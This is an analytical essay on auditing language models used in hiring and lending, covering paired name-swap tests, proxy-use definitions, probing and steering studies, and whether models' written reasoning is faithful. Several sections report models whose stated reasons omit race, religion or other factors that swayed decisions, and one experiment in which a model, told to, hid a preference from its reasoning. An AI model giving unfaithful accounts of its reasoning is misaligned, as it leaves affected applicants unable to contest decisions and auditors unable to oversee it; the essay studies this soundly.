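In Gao and colleagues' audit, changes in opposite directions nearly canceled out for GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It chose only the white name in 1,382 pairs and only the Black name in 1,421. The racial gap was 0.16 percentage points, which could have been chance, but the decision changed in almost 12 percent of pairs. That was about twice the rate for GPT-3.5, which had a clear racial gap. An applicant who loses an interview this way is no better off because someone of another race lost one too.

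*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when models only summarize résumés for someone else to judge. The study analyzed nearly a million summaries from four models, with the names on the résumés changed to suggest different races and sexes. The facts stayed mostly the same, but the evaluative language varied slightly with the name, especially in the most extreme summaries. When another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, its decisions were unstable, shifting sometimes in a candidate's favor and sometimes against, which an audit of average gaps could miss.

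Auditing models one at a time can also hide what happens to people who apply to many employers. Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of their ten models would choose a rival more than half the time. Post-training raised the share of excluded candidates from 5.6 to 17.3 percent, mainly because the models agreed more about whose skills fit the job. The models excluded 20.1 percent of candidates over 40, compared with 14.5 percent of younger ones. This is close to the accumulated harm that concerns defenders of the harm-based account.

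### The case for testing outputs, and its limit

The best reason to judge a model by its outputs is that the outputs are what affect people. Outputs can also reveal bias that a model's explanations leave out. In Karvonen and Marks's paired test, models favored candidates by race or sex, but their written reasoning never mentioned either.

Testing outputs also doesn't require the developer's cooperation. Gao and colleagues used commercial services that anyone can pay for, and researchers can run a similar experiment on human recruiters and compare the results. The auditor must be able to submit many applications, which is easy with a public language model but much harder with an employer's private screening system.

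A test, however, covers only the inputs the auditor tried. A test that changes names will not detect a penalty for mosque volunteering. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a system would pass a name test perfectly if it deleted names and pronouns, even though other details could still stand in for race or sex, as in Gillis's mortgage simulation. When they removed information like names and pronouns from the teaching applications, the impact ratios changed little, and the remaining text still revealed much about each applicant's race and sex.

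Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2015), in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, looked for a guarantee that would cover any decision rule, including untested ones. They proposed checking whether anyone could guess an applicant's sex from the data. If a model selects many more men than women, someone could use its decisions to guess, choosing "man" for each applicant it selects and "woman" for everyone else. In the warehouse example, these guesses would be wrong for 50 percent of the men and 35 percent of the women, an average error of 42.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

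More generally, let *b* be the share of women that a rule selects. If the rule's impact ratio is 0.80 or lower, guessing from its decisions must have an average error of no more than:

½ − *b* ÷ 8

With *b* at 0.35, this comes to about 45.6 percent. If every way of guessing sex from the data had a higher error than that, any rule that used only those data and selected at least 35 percent of women would meet the four-fifths guideline. An auditor could therefore certify the data without seeing the model.

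Nobody can try every way of guessing, though, and a failed guess, like a failed probe, may only mean that the method was too weak. Such a certificate would also cover only group rates, and ordinary job applications are unlikely to qualify for one, given how much Gaebler and colleagues' redacted applications still revealed.

If changing the name doesn't change the decision in any of 1,000 pairs drawn at random from an employer's applications, an auditor can be 95 percent confident that the decision would change in fewer than about 0.3 percent of such pairs. At a company that screens a million people a year, almost 3,000 decisions could still depend on a name. The auditor's claim also holds only while the applications, the prompt and the model stay the same.

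Testing every prompt in advance is also impractical. Ten company descriptions, four instructions against bias, two answer formats and two levels of selectivity make 160 combinations, even if the auditor never varies the résumés. An auditor who ran only the simple test would have passed Mistral Small 24B, although adding text from one company's careers page to the prompt produced an 11-point gap.

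## Can a model's stated reasons be trusted?

An auditor who can't test every prompt in advance could read the reasoning that a model writes before each decision. If that reasoning is faithful, it will include every factor that affected the decision, even those the auditor never thought to vary. Reasons also help the applicant, who usually sees only her own result and can't run a paired test.

### What an applicant can do with a reason

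Washington, DC, used a complex, proprietary model called IMPACT to help decide which teachers to fire, as part of a school reform that began in 2009. Teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why. Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* discusses this case alongside Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and execute a man without telling him the charge.

Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanation because they have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and to navigate an institution's rules. Suppose an employer tells Danielle that its model rejected her for lack of experience. She could point out two years of part-time work that the model missed, argue that the job doesn't need five years' experience, or work another year in her current job and reapply. On Vredenburgh's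 view, an institution that people can't reasonably avoid is neither fair nor legitimate unless they can respond in these ways.

These responses depend on the stated reason being faithful as well as legitimate. If the stated reason is Danielle's work history but her name lowered her score, correcting that history may change nothing, and she could spend a year gaining experience that doesn't raise her score. A false reason can leave her worse off than no reason, because she will contest the wrong thing.

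Even a faithful chain of thought might not satisfy the right to explanation that Vredenburgh defends. An intentional explanation gives the reasons a person acted on, a causal explanation describes what caused a decision, and a normative explanation gives the reasons in its favor. Vredenburgh's proposed right covers causal and normative explanations of an institution's rules, which experts would provide free of charge. These include causal explanations of how a system treats a whole population, and Danielle can't learn how the model treats other women from a paragraph about her alone.

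Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people affected, and that relying on an opaque system can violate those duties. On this view, the employer has its own reason to find out what influenced the model, even if nobody asks for an explanation. It can't have considered Danielle's application properly if it doesn't know whether her experience or her name led to the rejection.

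*No right to an explanation*, by contrast, argues that the right doesn't exist in most cases or for most kinds of explanation, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions. But even if Danielle has no right to a reason, an employer that chooses to give her one shouldn't mislead her, so it still matters whether the model's stated reasons are faithful.

A well-written justification no longer shows that anyone thought carefully about a case, because a language model can produce one for either result in seconds. An official who has to write out the grounds for a refusal may notice that they are weak. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) questions whether law and morality permit officials who decide cases to get their justifications so easily from generative AI.

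### Changing one factor and reading the reasoning

To test for faithfulness, a researcher changes one factor in the input, finds the cases where the decision changes, and checks whether the reasoning cites that factor. The researcher can also change a factor that the reasoning cites. If the model rejects Danielle for "lack of experience" and still rejects her after the researcher doubles her years of experience, lack of experience probably didn't decide the case.

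Miles Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early tests of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after worked examples whose correct answer was always "A". The models chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning that made A seem correct. The researchers reviewed 426 of these explanations and found only one that mentioned the pattern.

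They also used questions from BBQ, a benchmark about social stereotypes. In one, the narrator sees a Black man and a white man near a pharmacy, one chasing the other with a baseball bat, and the model must decide who was trying to rob the pharmacy. The model chose the Black man whichever man held the bat. When the Black man held it, the model's stated reason was that the chase was a sign of aggression. When the white man held it, the stated reason was that he might be trying to stop a robbery. Either explanation might seem plausible alone, so the inconsistency is visible only when the two are compared.

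Karvonen and Marks applied the test to hiring. They took three models that wrote brief reasoning and still showed a clear racial or gender gap, searched the reasoning for keywords, and had GPT-4o review it. Neither method found a justification that mentioned race or sex.

They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet more closely, because earlier work had suggested that models trained to reason at length might reason more faithfully. In the setting they chose, Claude selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often than white and male candidates with the same résumés. For 63 résumés, changing the candidate's apparent race or sex changed the decision, but Claude's reasoning never acknowledged race or sex. If those 63 were a random sample of such cases, the reasoning would probably acknowledge race or sex in less than 5 percent of them overall.

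### An automated search for unmentioned factors

Race and sex are obvious things to test, but Arcuschin and colleagues wanted to find influences that an auditor might not think of. They counted a factor as an unverbalized bias only if the reasoning mentioned it in no more than 30 percent of the pairs in which the decision changed.

Their search first sorts the applications into ten groups by similarity and takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 model, which doesn't see the tested model's responses, reads these 30 applications and suggests details that might sway a biased human evaluator. Another model then writes two versions of each application, one with the detail and one without. A further check discards the 42 percent of suggestions whose two versions differ in some other important way.

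Testing starts with 20 applications from each group and doubles the number at each stage. The program drops a factor if it appears too often in the model's stated reasons or is very unlikely to reach statistical significance. The program may test more than a hundred factors on one model. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about five in every hundred would look significant by chance, so the program divides the threshold by the number of factors to prevent this.

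Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search on seven models from 2025, using 1,336 job applications, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. They found 52 unverbalized biases, which changed acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. All the gender biases favored women, and all the racial or ethnic biases favored minority applicants. Some of the other biases concerned how applicants wrote.

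| What the application signaled | Model and task | Increase in acceptance (points) | Changed decisions in which the reasoning cited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Formal language | Gemma 3 27B, loans | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Female applicant | Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| Ability to speak Spanish | QwQ-32B, hiring | 4.0 | 11.8% |
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 3.7 | 12.4% |
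| Flawless English | Gemma 3 12B, loans | 3.5 | 1.0% |

In one pair of applications, Andre Thompson, a 55-year-old janitor with an income of $156,564 and a poor credit score, asked for a loan to buy a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude called the income exceptionally high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same income strong and approved the loan. Claude did not cite his ethnicity in its reasoning either time.

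In the religious example, adding one sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude's decision, though both versions of its reasoning discussed the same debt-to-income ratio. Claude treated the ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. The ratio may have influenced both decisions, so neither explanation is simply invented, but both leave out whatever made the ratio count for more in one case. Someone reading a single loan file would see a relevant factor, accurately reported, and have no reason to be suspicious.

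The figures in the last column of the table need careful interpretation because the models' responses were partly random and the researchers collected only one for each version. Some decisions would therefore have changed even if the factor had no influence. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, 68 applicants get the loan only with the minority religion and 31 only with the majority one. The approval rates differ by 3.7 percentage points, but if chance changes decisions equally often in each direction, religion may account for only 37 of the 99 changes. If the reasoning cites religion in 12 of the 99, and all 12 are among those 37, then it cites religion in about a third of the cases where religion changed the decision.

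That would put religion near the threshold for counting as openly cited. The ethnicity result is harder to explain away. Arcuschin and colleagues report that 5 to 20 percent of decisions changed in their tests. Even at 20 percent, a 6-point gap would mean ethnicity accounted for nearly a third of the changes. The same generous calculation gives an acknowledgment rate of only about 6 percent.

The search also depends on a language model, GPT-5-mini, to judge whether reasoning cites a factor. It agreed with human judges on 84 percent of a sample of 100. When it erred, it tended to find citations that the humans didn't see, so the search probably missed some biases. In a separate check, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favor certain loan applicants. In 40 cases they told it to hide the preference from its reasoning, and the search flagged 34. In another 40 they told it to state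 the preference openly, and the search correctly flagged none.

A factor missing from a model's stated reasons may still be legitimate, and an edit meant to change one factor can also change another. For example, a sentence about Spanish might indicate useful skills as well as ethnicity, though a follow-up test suggested that QwQ-32B wasn't simply favoring applicants who knew several languages. The search also can't find a bias missing from o3's suggestions.

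### Biased reasoning and biased answers

A model could also give a fair answer after openly prejudiced reasoning, or a prejudiced answer after neutral reasoning. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly biased reasoning correlates with biased answers. The researchers gave BBQ questions to five small open models and had a larger model, Llama 3 70B, label each piece of reasoning as biased or unbiased. The correlation ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56 for age, nationality and socioeconomic status, and stayed below 0.6 for every model and every kind of bias.

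The relationship is moderate, so an auditor can learn something about the answers from the reasoning, but much remains unexplained. Part of the gap may come from the measurements. Rajwal and colleagues counted every wrong answer as biased, but a small model can misread a question without relying on a stereotype. They also contrast their models with people, assuming that people's biased decisions come with biased thoughts. They tested no people, and implicit bias is an obvious counterexample to that assumption.

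In another experiment, Rajwal and colleagues showed that reasoning affects a model's answers. Inserting biased reasoning into the prompt made the answers more biased, and inserting unbiased reasoning generally made them fairer. The unbiased reasoning had a stronger effect when it came from the same model than when it came from another.

### Does writing reasons make decisions fairer?

If reasoning influences answers, requiring a model to reason might reduce its bias, just as having to justify a decision might make a manager more careful. Brief reasoning removed the racial gap in some of Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, but not when few candidates could be interviewed.

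*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) found a similar improvement in some models. It used a test that Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues had modeled on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure automatic associations in people. A model receives a list of words such as "career" and "family" and must pair each with a name such as "Ben" or "Julia". It scores 1 if it always follows the stereotype and 0 if it shows no preference. Across fifteen stereotypes, Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.59 without reasoning and 0.18 with it. OpenAI's models fell from 0.41 to 0.13, but that comparison is less reliable because it was between two different models, GPT-4.1 without reasoning and o3 with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B barely changed.

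Apsel and Jones then tested words unrelated to social groups. "Cause" is itself neutral but often appears near words like "damage" and "illness", while "restore" tends to appear near pleasant ones. Reasoning didn't reduce these associations, so it doesn't seem to make models less reliant on automatic associations in general. It may instead let them apply what they learned about stereotypes in training. If so, reasoning would do less to reduce preferences that developers haven't targeted, such as a preference for loan applicants who write formally.

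Results for small open models are worse. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) asked five of them questions about men and women that the text didn't give enough information to answer, so the correct response was always that nobody could tell. On the BBQ benchmark, step-by-step reasoning raised the share of correct responses from 43 to 76 percent for Llama 3 8B and from 64 to 95 percent for Mistral 7B. But on SocioEconomicQA, a newer benchmark, it lowered the share from 85 to 68 percent for QwQ-32B, a model specially trained to reason.

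Three of the researchers labeled 257 pieces of reasoning by hand and used the labels to train programs that classified another 27,308. The reasoning was about as likely to be logically coherent when the answer was biased as when it was correct. Some biased answers followed openly biased statements, but others contradicted the reasoning before them or relied on a detail of the question's wording.

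Openly biased statements appeared only on SocioEconomicQA, the one benchmark published after all five models' training data ended. Pearman and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to respond cautiously to the older tests but didn't extend that caution to new questions. Neutral reasoning on a well-known benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how a model will reason when it screens real applicants.

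### What an omission shows

These experiments do not establish that models lie about their reasons. A model that doesn't mention ethnicity may be hiding its influence, or the process that writes the reasoning may have no access to that influence, as when a person sincerely misdescribes why she preferred one candidate. Developers may also have trained the model to avoid remarks about race, without anyone intending to conceal a racial preference. The instructed-bias experiment shows that a model can keep a preference out of its reasoning when told to, but not that it does so without instructions.

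Arcuschin and colleagues don't claim that a model is hiding the factors it omits, and they argue that the omission undermines oversight whether or not it is deliberate. That is right for an auditor's purposes, and the distinction makes little practical difference to Danielle, who can't contest a factor that nobody mentions. Whether the omission is deliberate does matter for blame, and for predicting what a model would do if an auditor asked it directly. A model that deliberately hid one factor might hide others, whereas one that had no access to what influenced it might report those influences better with different training.

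More encouragingly, résumé screening may be an unusually poor test of written reasoning. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes each token, so on a long calculation it has to write down intermediate results and use them later. That text is harder to separate from the process that produces the answer. Rejecting a résumé requires no such steps, so the model may favor an answer before it writes any reasoning and then write reasoning that justifies it. Karvonen and Marks make this point themselves and suggest that faithfulness may vary greatly between kinds of task.

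The argument is plausible, but it is only limited reassurance in hiring and lending, where most decisions are judgments about how much weight to give different facts. Arcuschin and colleagues note that even when a model can't do a task without written steps, those steps may not include everything it used. A model could correctly calculate an applicant's debt-to-income ratio, line by line, and still treat the result more leniently for applicants of one religion than for those of another.

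Training a model to reason doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a similar model that wasn't trained to reason, on loan applications. They found the same number of unverbalized biases in each, though not the same ones. They also discarded almost the same share of candidate factors for each model because the model had cited them.

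Citing a factor can be as hard to interpret as omitting it. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other six models. It mentioned one factor related to race in 67.5 percent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. In admissions decisions, Grok sometimes cited an applicant's background in her favor on the grounds that it "adds diversity value". That reason may be faithful, but many people would not consider it legitimate.

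In loan decisions, Grok noted applicants' heritage and called it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". It may have set the information aside, as a careful loan officer would, or it may have used it anyway. The definition of unverbalized bias counts the remark as a citation either way. Of the 30 biases that the search found in the other six models, only three were reported for Grok. Ten were dropped because Grok mentioned them and 17 because they had no statistically significant effect. Those 17 factors may still have had smaller effects on Grok's decisions, since with 1,000 to 2,000 pairs the search could reliably detect only effects of at least about 4 to 5 points.

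An auditor could check Grok's claim that heritage is irrelevant with a paired test, by changing only the applicant's heritage and seeing whether the decision changes. Reasoning that doesn't mention race contains no such claim to check. Yet an auditor who approved models whenever their reasoning avoided race would prefer Claude's account of the janitor's income to Grok's remark about heritage.

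## Is a model unfair if its outputs are equal but its representations are biased?

Suppose a model passes every paired test an auditor tries and its reasoning never mentions race, but a probe can predict from its activations whether an applicant is Black or white. The model is fair under the output standard but unfair under the strict representation standard, because its activations encode race. Under the weaker representation standard, its fairness depends on what it does with that information.

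### Presence, use and potential use

A successful probe shows presence, meaning that the activations carry information about race. Use means that this information changes decisions on ordinary applications. Potential use means that someone could make the model act on the information, for example through steering.

| Finding | Typical evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | A probe predicts race from the activations | Whether the information affects any decision |
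| Use | Changing only the name changes decisions | Whether the use is justified |
| Potential use | Steering changes decisions | Whether anything similar happens in practice |

The distinction matters because presence and potential use are true of almost every human loan officer, including the fair ones. An officer who meets applicants in person usually notices their race, and could follow a manager's order to reject Black applicants.

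The word "proxy" tends to blur the distinction. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, contrasts the claim that zip code is a proxy for race in lending with the claim that a credit model uses zip code as a proxy for race. The first is about how well zip codes predict race, which Tschantz calls capacity, and the second is about what the model does. So many features have some capacity that an auditor could flag almost any of them as a proxy on that basis. Tschantz doesn't settle on one definition of proxy discrimination, but holds that it generally requires the model to use the proxy.

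### A definition of proxy use

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines proxy use precisely. It treats a model as a program, which uses a proxy if the result of some step inside it is strongly associated with the protected attribute and influences the final output.

The association must run both ways, so that race predicts the result of the step and the result predicts race. Suppose a bank lends only to people from two suburbs, one mostly white and one mostly Black, and rejects everyone from two other suburbs, also one of each. An applicant's suburb predicts her race, but whether she lives in an approved suburb does not, so the bank isn't using race. If one-way prediction were enough, most machine-learning models would count as using race, because their inputs taken together can usually predict it.

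Perfect proxies are rare, so Datta and colleagues measure association on a scale from 0 to 1:

association = information the two variables share ÷ total information in both

To measure influence, they replace the step's result for one applicant with that of another applicant chosen at random, and calculate how often the decision changes. An auditor sets a threshold for each measure. In one test, they trained a decision tree to predict high incomes from census records that didn't include sex. The tree's first question was about relationship status, which usually revealed sex because the possible answers included "husband" and "wife".

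The definition doesn't imply that every proxy use is wrong. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a companion paper by the same researchers, describes a model that predicts which students will get poor grades. One of its steps checks whether a student studies very little, which is a proxy for drinking. The researchers considered this acceptable because study time is clearly relevant to grades. Their method finds the step, and people decide whether it is acceptable.

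### Equal approvals from opposite rules

A bank can use race and still approve every group at the same rate. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that wants to lend mainly to white people and conceals this by also approving people who probably won't accept a loan. Suppose it has 1,000 applicants, half living in white areas and half in Black areas. Half of each group are highly interested in a loan. For simplicity, assume that area matches race exactly.

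| | White areas | Black areas |
|---|---|---|
| High interest | 250 applicants, all approved | 250 applicants, all rejected |
| Low interest | 250 applicants, all rejected | 250 applicants, all approved |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% |
| Loans accepted | 200 | 25 |

The last row assumes that 80 percent of approved applicants with high interest accept the loan, compared with 10 percent of those with low interest. The bank achieves group parity in approvals, but white applicants end up with eight times as many loans.

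Switching an applicant's area between white and Black changes the decision in all 1,000 pairs. The bank approves only the white-area version in 500 pairs and only the Black-area version in the other 500. The average gap and McNemar's statistic are therefore both zero, so the bank passes the loose reading of the paired test. It fails the strict reading as badly as possible, because every decision changes. On Datta and colleagues' measures, area has an association of 1 with race and an influence of 0.5, because replacing an applicant's area with that of a randomly chosen applicant changes the decision half the time.

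An auditor with only the approval records, sorted by race, could not distinguish this bank from one that decided by coin toss. Reading the bank's program would expose the rule, but counting the loans that people accepted or running a strict paired test on area would too. The case therefore counts against relying on average approval rates, and does not show that output tests in general would miss the problem.

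### Can inputs and outputs define proxy use?

Datta and colleagues also prove a more general result: no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can have four properties that seem reasonable. The properties are:

- If race is an input that affects the output, the model has proxy use of race.
- Replacing an input with a calculation that predicts it perfectly does not remove proxy use.
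- Adding or dropping an input that never affects the output makes no difference.
- If all of a model's inputs are statistically independent of race, it has no proxy use of race.

*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* contains the proof, which three small lending programs can illustrate. Each applicant has one number for interest (1 for high, 0 for low) and one for race (1 for white, 0 for Black). In this example, interest is independent of race. Each applicant also has a code, which is 1 if the two numbers differ and 0 if they match.

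Program 1 receives the code and the applicant's race, and approves her if the two differ. Race affects the decision, so the program has proxy use by the first property. Program 2 receives interest and race, computes the code, and then does what Program 1 does. It also has proxy use by the second property.

| Applicant | Interest | Race | Code | Program 2's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High interest, white | 1 | 1 | 0 | Approve |
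| High interest, Black | 1 | 0 | 1 | Approve |
| Low interest, white | 0 | 1 | 1 | Reject |
| Low interest, Black | 0 | 0 | 0 | Reject |

Program 2 approves everyone with high interest and nobody else, because race enters the calculation twice and cancels out. Program 3 reads only interest and makes the same decisions. By the third property, dropping race from Program 2's inputs makes no difference, so Program 3 must also have proxy use. But the fourth property implies that Program 3 can't have proxy use, because interest is independent of race.

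Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by looking at how a program is written. By their definition, Program 2 uses race and Program 3 does not, even though nobody could tell them apart by submitting applications.

One could also avoid the contradiction by giving up the second property. Program 2 never treats a Black applicant differently from a white applicant with the same interest, so it is hard to say whom its use of race wrongs. The theorem shows that anyone who wants all four properties has to look inside the program, but not that a fair decision requires the absence of proxy use. The best reason to worry about Program 2 is that if an engineer later removed one of the two steps that involve race, the other would start to affect decisions.

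Datta and colleagues search for proxies by testing the expressions in a program one at a time, which works for decision trees and other simple models. A language model has far too many expressions to test this way, and information about race may be spread across many that each have little influence. Researchers therefore usually study language models with probes and steering.

### Equal mortgage decisions and different activations

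Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England, used steering to study a model whose mortgage decisions were almost equal for white-named and Black-named applicants. Their main model was Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 48 layers. They report that it approved 27.27 percent of the 1,500 white-named applications and 27.13 percent of the matching Black-named ones. It made different decisions in only 22 pairs, approving just the white-named application in 12 and just the Black-named one in 10. A difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.83). The model was also about equally confident in its decisions for both groups.

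At each layer, they then subtracted the average activations for white-named applications from the average for Black-named ones. The length of this difference grew from near zero at the start of the network to about 1,200 in the next-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the final layer. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies information about race as it works, then suppresses it before answering.

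Much of the growth in the difference may just reflect larger activations overall, since the difference was only about 1 percent of the size of the activations both at layer 24, where it began to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked. The drop at the end may come from the rescaling that transformers normally apply to their activations after the last layer.

For the steering experiment, Tripathy and Buckmann used 100 pairs of applications. Gemma had approved 32 of the white-named versions and 31 of the Black-named ones. They pushed the 32 approved white-named applications toward the Black average by adding the difference between the two averages to their activations, at one layer at a time and at up to 40 times its original length. The strongest push turned nearly all 32 approvals into denials between layers 18 and 24, but did little in early or late layers. Pushing Black-named applications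 toward the white average had much less effect, and neither direction turned many denials into approvals.

Tripathy and Buckmann take this asymmetry as evidence of a directional bias that output tests can't detect. But an application near the cutoff is easier to flip than one the model confidently rejects, and Gemma rejected more than two-thirds of the applications. To compare the directions fairly, a researcher would have to match the applications by how strongly the model favored its original decision.

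The difference was largest in the late layers, but steering there had almost no effect. To test whether the late difference was just noise, Tripathy and Buckmann copied the difference from layer 46 to layer 24. At only 10 times its length, it reversed all 32 approvals there, so it can affect decisions when placed earlier in the network. It was also more effective than layer 24's own difference at the same multiplier, but that comparison is hard to interpret because the difference from layer 46 is much longer and they don't report adjusting for this.

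Two other models also made equal decisions and showed a growing internal difference, but they responded differently to steering. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering worked in later layers and was most effective on Black-named applications, the opposite of the earlier asymmetry. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering produced no reliable reversals. At the layers where it had an effect, the model assigned less than half of its probability to the two permitted answers, which suggests that steering had made its output incoherent. An audit that allows only those two answers would still record an approval or a denial.

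Tripathy and Buckmann also tried to find out what the internal difference represents by using sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break activations down into thousands of features that each correspond to a recognizable concept. At the four layers of Gemma they examined, the features that differed most between Black-named and white-named applications had no evident connection with race. They suggest that information about race may be spread over many features, or that their autoencoders were too small to isolate it. The difference may also partly reflect something else about the names, such as how common they are.

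More generally, they found that changing Gemma's instructions or training it a little more could make it stop treating the two groups equally.

### What can a strong push show?

Changing a name also tests the effect of changing the activations, by exactly the amount that a name changes them. In Gemma, this changed 22 decisions in 1,500 pairs, with no clear preference for either group. The steering experiment tested a change 40 times as large as the average difference. Since that difference is about 1 percent of the size of the activations, steering changed them by about 40 percent of their size. A single name may shift the activations by more than the average difference, but probably by much less than 40 percent of their size.

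Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common ways of changing activations, including adding an average difference, often produce activations unlike those that ordinary inputs produce. This can be harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but it can also activate parts of the network that are normally inactive.

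In their example, a tiny network uses four numbers to classify inputs as A or B. One of its units adds the first two numbers and subtracts the last two, and it affects the answer only if the result is above zero. No ordinary input produces a positive result, so the unit normally does nothing. The average difference between A inputs and B inputs is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the B input (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit now computes:

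0.5 + 0.5 − 1 − (−0.5) = 0.5

The network changes its answer to A only because of a unit that plays no part in its ordinary A decisions. A researcher who saw only the new answer might think she had discovered how the network recognizes A. In this example, the push was no longer than the average difference.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for this problem in real language models. They added hidden pathways to four models and confirmed that the pathways were inactive on every test sentence. This let them identify which interventions produced the expected answer only by activating a hidden pathway. Two common measures of how far activations are from natural ones did worse than guessing at identifying these misleading successes on one task, which was to continue sentences like "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

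Liu and Chen also tested unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on unusual activity in individual units. In Qwen2.5 7B, about 30 percent did for one deliberately restricted intervention on a grammar task. These results suggest that hidden pathways rarely explain ordinary successes, but they are only limited reassurance about Gemma, because Liu and Chen multiplied average differences by at most 5 and their method can miss unusual combinations of units that each look normal.

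Tripathy and Buckmann did include a placebo test. They calculated differences between groups of names from the same race and steered the model with those instead, which reversed far fewer approvals. But these placebo differences were also much smaller, and Tripathy and Buckmann don't report lengthening them to match. The test supports the claim that names from different races produce a larger internal difference than names from the same race, but it can't show that the direction of the push mattered more than its size.

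A push of the same length in the opposite direction, moving Black-named applications toward the white average, had much less effect. This asymmetry is better evidence that direction matters, so the larger effect is probably not just general damage to the model. It is still unclear whether the effective push worked through the process Gemma uses for ordinary applications.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), another study of Gemma 3, compared the changes that steering made to the activations with the natural variation between 3,000 trials. Similar-sized changes at two neighboring positions in the text had very different effects on the model's stated confidence, so disruption alone couldn't explain the results. Comparing the mortgage model's activations in the same way would show how far the steered ones were from any that a real application could produce.

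Tripathy and Buckmann's experiments therefore establish presence and a form of potential use, but they provide little evidence of use, because changing the name, the most direct test, made almost no difference. The claim that Gemma suppresses a bias also holds only if Gemma would otherwise have acted on race. A comparison with Gemma before Google trained it to follow instructions might have helped to test this, but that version approved every application. Tripathy and Buckmann acknowledge that the role of this training remains unclear.

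### An internal estimate of competence

Any model that reads names will represent them somehow, so a name's effect on activations is not necessarily a bias. An internal judgment that women are less competent would be more troubling. Fuentes and Mueller looked for such judgments with the expertise score they compute from a model's activations.

Fuentes and Mueller gave three small open models 100 questions from each of 20 professions and added a line about the person asking, such as "For reference, I'm a woman". Besides the expertise score, they measured how hard each answer was to read, on the theory that a model writes more complex answers for experts. Steering toward expertise did make the answers harder to read.

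The expertise score varied more with race, sex and income than the difficulty of the answers did. Gemma 2 2B gave higher scores to white and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma 2 9B gave relatively high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users, so the pattern didn't fit any single stereotype. The answers also tended to be simpler for low-income users, and an auditor could have found that bias without looking inside the models.

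The second experiment used 111 résumés for an information technology job, with names that suggested different races and sexes. Steering had large effects. Gemma 2 2B normally recommended hiring 49.6 percent of the candidates. Pushing its activations toward expertise raised this to 74.6 percent, and pushing them away lowered it to 24.8 percent. Hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or sex. The main text states that the internal signals did differ between groups, but an appendix reports no significant differences in them. If the appendix is correct, the experiment shows that the expertise direction can influence hiring decisions, but it does not show that race or sex biased the models' estimates of the candidates.

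The result for Llama 3 8B also shows how steering can mislead, because a direction can control a model's decisions under steering without explaining the decisions it normally makes. Pushing the model's activations away from expertise cut its hiring rate from 95.3 to 41.2 percent. Without steering, though, the candidates it rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted.

To show that a hidden judgment of competence is biasing a hiring model, researchers would need to find that an applicant's sex changes the judgment and that changes of that size alter decisions on the same task. Hiring rates could still be equal if something else in the model compensated. For instance, a model might underrate women's experience and then give women a bonus. If the bonus corrected the error exactly for every woman, the model would be like Program 2. If it corrected the error only on average,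 some women would lose interviews that men with the same résumés would get, and a strict paired test could find these cases.

### When the output is more biased than the interior

A model's outputs can also seem fair under one prompt and biased under another. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, studied four models that process images and text. They created pictures of people in 15 occupations, with no visible sign of each person's sex. Three of the models almost always avoided mentioning sex when asked what the person was doing. When forced to guess the person's sex, all four usually answered "male", even for occupations in which most workers are women. They called between 88 and 97 percent of the hairdressers male, although 92 percent of American hairdressers are women.

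The researchers then measured whether each model's activations were closer to words like "mother" or words like "father". For hairdressers, florists and several other occupations, the activations were closer to the female words in the middle layers, but this association weakened or disappeared in the later layers. The middle layers matched a stereotype about the occupation, while the model's answer reflected a different assumption, that an unidentified person is a man. Removing the female association would not make these answers fairer, and might make them more likely to be "male".

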